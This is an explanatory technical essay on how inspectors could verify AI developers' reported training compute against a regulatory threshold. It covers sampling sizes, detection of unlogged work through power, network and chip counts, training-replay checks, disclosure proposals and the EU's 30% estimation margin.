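Every sample size so far has relied on two assumptions: that the log lists all of the developer's work, and that an investigation always reveals what a sampled unit was really for. Frequentist and calibrated Bayesian audits need both assumptions, because a risk limit only controls error from random sampling.

Suppose the developer trains the new model for another 0.2×10²⁵ FLOP on chips that don't appear in the log, and all 40,000 logged units are correct. Whether the inspector draws 59 of them or 5,900, every one will match. The chance of accepting this false report is 100%, although the plan was meant to limit it to 5%.

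A Bayesian inspector can at least include the possibility of missing work in the prior. Suppose there is an 85% chance that the report is true, a 10% chance that 5% of the units are misstated, and a 5% chance that the log is accurate but leaves out enough work to hide a threshold crossing. After 59 clean units, the probability of the second case falls from 10% to about 0.5%. The probability of the third rises slightly, to 5.5%, because an accurate log with missing work always produces a clean sample. Even if the inspector checked all 40,000 units and found no errors, the chance that the report is false would still be 5.6%. An inspector who requires that chance to be no more than 5% could therefore never accept the report without other evidence that nothing is missing.

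### Finding work that is missing from the log

Arms control inspectors treat accounting for every chip that could train a model as a separate problem from confirming that the chips do what the developer declared. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls the first completeness and the second correctness. Sampling a log tests only correctness. To test completeness, the inspector needs a total from another source.

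One source of evidence is the chip count described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. The developer keeps a registry of what the chips were used for, which the inspectors verify, and must then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

In the running example, the log covers 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP, or about 27 million chip-hours on H100s at 50% utilization. The hidden 0.2×10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.1 million chip-hours, so the inspector has to account for the chips' time to within about 4%. Idle time makes this difficult. If the developer reports that the chips were idle 7% of the time, that is 2 million chip-hours, and it could hide the crossing by using a little over half of them for training.

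The inspector could deal with this by building the sampling frame from the chip count instead of the log. Every chip-hour in the inventory, including the supposedly idle ones, would then belong to some unit, and a unit without a record would count as misstated. Adding the idle time lowers the tolerance from 5% to 4.6% and raises the clean sample from 59 units to 64. Checking five more units seems like little extra work for closing such a large gap. This approach doesn't help with chips missing from the inventory, such as those a developer rents from another company.

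Network traffic could provide a second record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes attaching simple devices to a data centre's cables to record what passes between the machines. The developer would keep the recordings, and the inspector would receive only their cryptographic fingerprints. A job that the developer left out of its log would still produce traffic, so an inspector could pick some traffic at random and ask the developer which log entry explains it. The design is a working draft, and it needs guards or cameras to make sure nobody rewires the machines to bypass the devices.

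The third source is electricity. Parshall estimates that 16 H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, use about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American households. The hidden training in the example would occupy 128 such chips, or eight sites of that size, for a year. Each site would be fairly easy to spot if it had its own electricity meter, because only about 16% of U.S. commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, and very few of the larger ones use power at a steady rate day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, just 6 did.

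Utilities have found loads like this before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from its power lines and meters to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

Chips behind the meter of a large factory would be much harder to find. Parshall calculates that a national search for them could require roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the U.S. workplace safety agency carries out. That might be reasonable under an arms control treaty, but a regulator who doubts one company's report could hardly ask for it.

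Electricity use is also a rough guide to what happens inside a known data centre. Cooling adds 30% to 110% to the servers' own consumption, depending on the site, while the hidden training would add about 4%. The meters can detect a 4% difference, but the inspector would also need to know how much electricity the declared work should have used. Parshall expects that combining grid data with monitoring inside the facility could tightly bound the amount of hidden computation, but leaves this for future work.

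### Proposals for routine disclosure

In November 2026, two proposals called for AI companies to produce much of this evidence routinely. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers. The purpose is to let companies prove that they are slowing down AI development, rather than to show whether one model crossed a threshold. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation (correctness) and that there is no other compute (completeness).

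Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what the companies would log. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window, plus some details that depend on the kind of work:

- for research and development, the owner, the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that it started;
- for customers' use, the account, the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and the text itself unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep it;
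- for the company's own use of its models, much the same details, with links to any research jobs that the model launched;
- for monitoring, the owner, the model, the number of tokens and the work that it monitors.

An inspector could more easily find entries like the synthetic-data job that a team logged as research in March if the log had a field for whether a job's output feeds into training and the company kept it up to date.

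AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the work by whether it makes AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, research that does so takes 64% of a company's compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle. The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of the research projects that it says don't improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest 30 projects, drawn in proportion to the compute they used.

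Drawing projects in proportion to their compute has the same effect as dividing the log into equal units of compute and drawing units at random. If 5% of the logged compute was really for capabilities research, an auditor who investigated 30 projects drawn this way would have a 21% chance of finding nothing wrong. Meeting a 5% risk limit would require drawing 59 projects.

Larsen and Dean don't consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The 6% is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured error rate. They write in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

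The 6% seems to describe how far the published shares could be from the truth, whereas a 5% risk limit is a probability. If the 6% is a share of all compute, the error in the running example could be 0.29×10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the gap of 0.2×10²⁵. An audit that accurate could show whether a company had cut its capabilities research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but not whether a model was just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

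The categories also differ. Dean and Larsen count experiments that improve algorithms as capabilities research, whereas the EU lets developers leave exploratory research out of a model's total. An inspector could use the same log for both purposes but would have to classify the jobs again.

### When the check can be wrong

Suppose that an investigation catches only 80% of misstated units. If 5% of the log is misstated, each draw has a 4% chance of exposing the report, and a 5% risk limit requires

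n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 ≈ 73.4

or 74 clean units instead of 59. Less reliable checks raise the number quickly:

| Share of misstated units that the check catches | Clean units for a 5% risk limit | Risk if the inspector stops at 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 4.8% |
| 80% | 74 | 9% |
| 50% | 119 | 22% |
| 20% | 299 | 55% |

This treats each miss as random. A developer that knew what the check tends to miss could disguise all 2,000 units in the same way, so the inspector should use the detection rate for the best available disguise. If that rate is zero, even checking every unit would not reveal the disguise.

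An inspector can check some work by doing it again. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says it used next, in the same order and with the same settings, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the difference as

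error = ‖Ŵ₂ − W₂‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ₂ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)]

W₁ and W₂ are the developer's two checkpoints, Ŵ₂ is the end point of the inspector's own run, and the double bars stand for distance. The error is the distance between the two end points divided by the average distance the two runs travelled from the start. The segment passes if the error is below a limit ε (epsilon).

The limit can't be zero, because honest runs don't match exactly. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. But if the computer starts with −65,504 + 1, it rounds the answer back to −65,504, and the total is 0. Different chips add in different orders. In another example, the same short multiplication gives 0 on an Nvidia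 L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Such differences can build up over a long training run.

Honest training results vary between chips, so a check needs a limit loose enough to accept that variation but strict enough to reject false work. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit by repeating honest training on different chips and measuring how much the results vary. It compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each training step changes the parameters, because a deviation can be harder to see in the parameters. The system caught every attack tested, including skipped data, lower numerical precision and an attack designed to stay within the limit. It wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results under fixed conditions, and at most 1.1% when a limit was reused for different data, settings or chips.

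Small error rates like these matter when the inspector draws many units. If they apply to each unit, the chance of at least one false alarm in 59 honest units is 26% at a rate of 0.5% and 48% at 1.1%. The clean-sample rule would then keep the inspector from accepting many true reports. A sequential audit can still end in acceptance after some false alarms, as it can after some careless labels, but the false alarms make it longer.

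Su and colleagues designed their system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model and worry that the provider will do less work than it promised or tamper with the result. A developer that underreports compute to stay under a threshold is hiding extra work, and the study's findings don't show how well the system would detect that extra work.

Badash and colleagues offer a way to avoid the limit. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and in every test they reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. An inspector who could do the same for the rest of the computation could demand an exact match, which would remove both kinds of error. But one unit in the running example takes an eight-chip server three days, and an ordinary processor would take far longer, so the inspector could probably repeat only small parts of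 it.

### More checks don't fix a bad limit

In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) tested whether repeating an unreliable check helps, using a system that answers questions with a language model, a search step and an outside tool. The verifier reran the language model on the same question, measured how far the new answers were from the recorded one, and accepted the record if the median distance was below a fixed limit.

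Using the distance limit, the verifier accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers to unrelated questions. But when the recorded answer was a fabricated response to the right question, the verifier accepted it in 27 of 29 trials, even with five repetitions each. More repetitions didn't help because they only make the estimate of the distance more precise, and a good fabrication is within the limit.

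When Alimoğlu calculated a separate limit for each answer, based on how much the repetitions varied, the verifier caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and rejected no honest answers. The best fixed limit that rejected no honest answers caught 9.

Nobody has run this test on training records, so the rates don't apply to them, but they illustrate how much the required sample size depends on how often the check catches misstatements. If a check of compute units caught 2 in 29 misstated ones, a 5% risk limit would require 868 clean units, but if it caught 19 in 29, 90 would be enough. An inspector should probably improve the check before buying a larger sample. The tests of the check also need to include realistic forgeries, since the 104 correct rejections had made the first limit look much better than it was.

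### Watching the electricity instead

Re-running a job shows that it gives the recorded result, but not that the chips did nothing else at the same time. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that might show this. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Without any examples of the chip training a model, a program learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or answering users, and then flagged anything that looked different.

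The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with normal work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

This result is impressive, but the experiment used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and nobody adjusted the disguises to fool this particular program. One false alarm is also too few to estimate a rate. If every chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a 560-chip-hour unit in the running example would produce about 64. Nearly every honest unit would then set off the alarm at least once, so the inspector would have to look at how much of the time the alarm was on.

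The method also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a missing recording causes an obvious failure. When the program had learned only one kind of declared work, its alarm was on 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Contaminated recordings are worse because nobody notices them. The program sets its alarm level from 340 windows of declared work, and adding 18 windows of training to these stopped it from detecting any of one kind of disguised training, without causing more false alarms. Testing with undisguised training wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the program still caught more than 99% of it.

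An inspector would therefore have to control the recordings as carefully as the random draw. If the program missed a disguise completely, sampling more units would not help.

Under the EU's rules, generating synthetic training data counts towards the total but running evaluations doesn't. The two would presumably look much the same in power measurements, because in both cases the chips are running a finished model. Re-running the jobs wouldn't separate them either. The March job would reproduce its recorded output exactly, but its entry would still be wrong because the error concerns what somebody did with the output later.

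Even a perfect proof of a computation would not show how its output was later used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that a particular response came from it. An inspector could use such proofs to confirm which model produced a batch of text, but would still have to trace the data to find out whether that text ended up in a training set.

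### Counting the training data

Following the data also provides a check on the main training run. If the developer in the running example really used 8.34 trillion training tokens, 25% more than the reported 6.67 trillion, the total rises from 8×10²⁴ FLOP to

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (8.34 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

and the model reaches the threshold. The extra 1.67 trillion tokens need computation from somewhere. The developer could log it as other work, which a sample might expose, or leave it out of the log. It could also fit the tokens into the reported chip-hours by running the chips at 62.5% utilization and reporting 50%. In that case every unit of other work would be correct, and the sample would reveal nothing.

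Choi and colleagues try to verify the data directly. The developer hands over the training data, the code and the checkpoints, and the inspector tests whether this record could really have produced the model. One test uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just seen. For a text d and a checkpoint W, the measure of memorization is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

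where the loss shows how badly the model predicts a text. In experiments with small language models, memorization was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the text, and then faded. If a text shows no such jump where the developer says the model saw it, the developer may not have used it there.

The inspector can turn this into an estimate by setting a threshold at the jump size that 90% of unseen texts exceed by chance, so that 10% fall below it. Perhaps 1% of the texts from the segment that the model did train on also fall below it. If 4% of the texts in a reported segment fall below the threshold, then at most 4/10, or 40%, of that segment can be texts that the developer listed but never used. The inspector needs only a small sample of the texts.

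This check catches invented data, but a developer close to a threshold has a reason to leave tokens out of the record instead. Other parts of the method seem more useful for detecting omitted tokens. The developer has to commit before training to a random seed that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Otherwise it could present a partly trained model as a random starting point and leave all the earlier training out of the record. The last checkpoint also has to match the finished model. With both ends fixed, any unreported training has to lie between two checkpoints.

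If the developer spread the 1.67 trillion tokens evenly over the run, re-running almost any segment should give the wrong end point. If it put them all in a few segments, the parameters would probably move unusually far in those segments. The inspector can look for that in every segment, because comparing two checkpoints takes little computation. By Choi and colleagues' estimate, their less compute-intensive checks use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. For the example's model, that is about 10²³ FLOP, the same amount as 100 units of the log.

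The checks have no mathematical guarantee, and Choi and colleagues expect them to miss changes to a few data points. That matters little if the gap to the threshold is 25%. But if a developer reported 0.99×10²⁵ FLOP, about 1% more tokens would be enough to cross the 10²⁵ threshold, and an inspector would be much less likely to notice them.

Su and colleagues later attacked the memorization test and two other earlier methods with small, targeted changes to the training, and each method failed in at least one setting. Much of the newer work, including theirs, relies on re-running random segments of a training run from records that the provider has sealed. These methods also require choosing a sample size, but for segments of a training run instead of units of a log.

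There has been less progress on confidentiality. Choi and colleagues assumed an inspector who could see all the data and keep it secret, and left better protection to future work. Su and colleagues' system doesn't keep the data private during a dispute. A developer may well regard its training data as its most valuable secret, so confidentiality could be a bigger obstacle than the accuracy of the tests.

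### When the permitted error is larger than the gap

Suppose that all of this works. The log is complete, every check is correct and the token count is right. The EU's rules can still leave the inspector without an answer, because they allow developers' estimates a margin of 30%. A report of 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP can stand for anything up to

1.3 × 0.8×10²⁵ = 1.04×10²⁵ FLOP

which is over the threshold. In the example, this would happen if the training run's real utilization was 65% instead of the assumed 50%. The developer would have described every job honestly and stayed within the permitted margin. The inspector could investigate all 40,000 units of other work without finding a single error.

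The regulator therefore has to decide what counts as a false report. If it counts only reports outside the 30% margin, the hidden training would have to exceed 0.24×10²⁵ FLOP, or 6% of the other work, and 49 clean units would be enough. If it counts any report that hides a model's crossing of the threshold, the tolerance is 5% and the inspector needs 59 clean units, but only if the figure for the main run is exact. A developer that hid 0.22×10²⁵ FLOP would have crossed the threshold with a report still within 30% of the truth.

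A cautious inspector could assume that the main run was as large as the margin allows and test whether the other work hides the rest of the gap. With 4.0×10²⁵ FLOP of other work and a 5% risk limit, the samples would be:

| Reported (FLOP) | Largest total within the margin | Clean units if the report is exact | Clean units allowing for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5×10²⁵ | 0.65×10²⁵ | 23 | 33 |
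| 0.6×10²⁵ | 0.78×10²⁵ | 29 | 53 |
| 0.7×10²⁵ | 0.91×10²⁵ | 39 | 132 |
| 0.75×10²⁵ | 0.975×10²⁵ | 47 | 478 |
| 0.8×10²⁵ | 1.04×10²⁵ | 59 | no sample is enough |

(This ignores errors in the size of the other units, which would raise the numbers further.)

For low reports, the margin adds a few units to the required sample. Above about 0.77×10²⁵ FLOP, the largest permitted total exceeds the threshold, and the inspector needs a better estimate of the main run before a sample can show whether the true total is below the threshold. A regulator could reasonably require a narrower margin for reports that high, because training is over by the time of an inspection and the developer could have measured its utilization. For a report of 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP, a margin of 10% would put the largest permitted total at 0.88×10²⁵, and 99 clean units would be enough.
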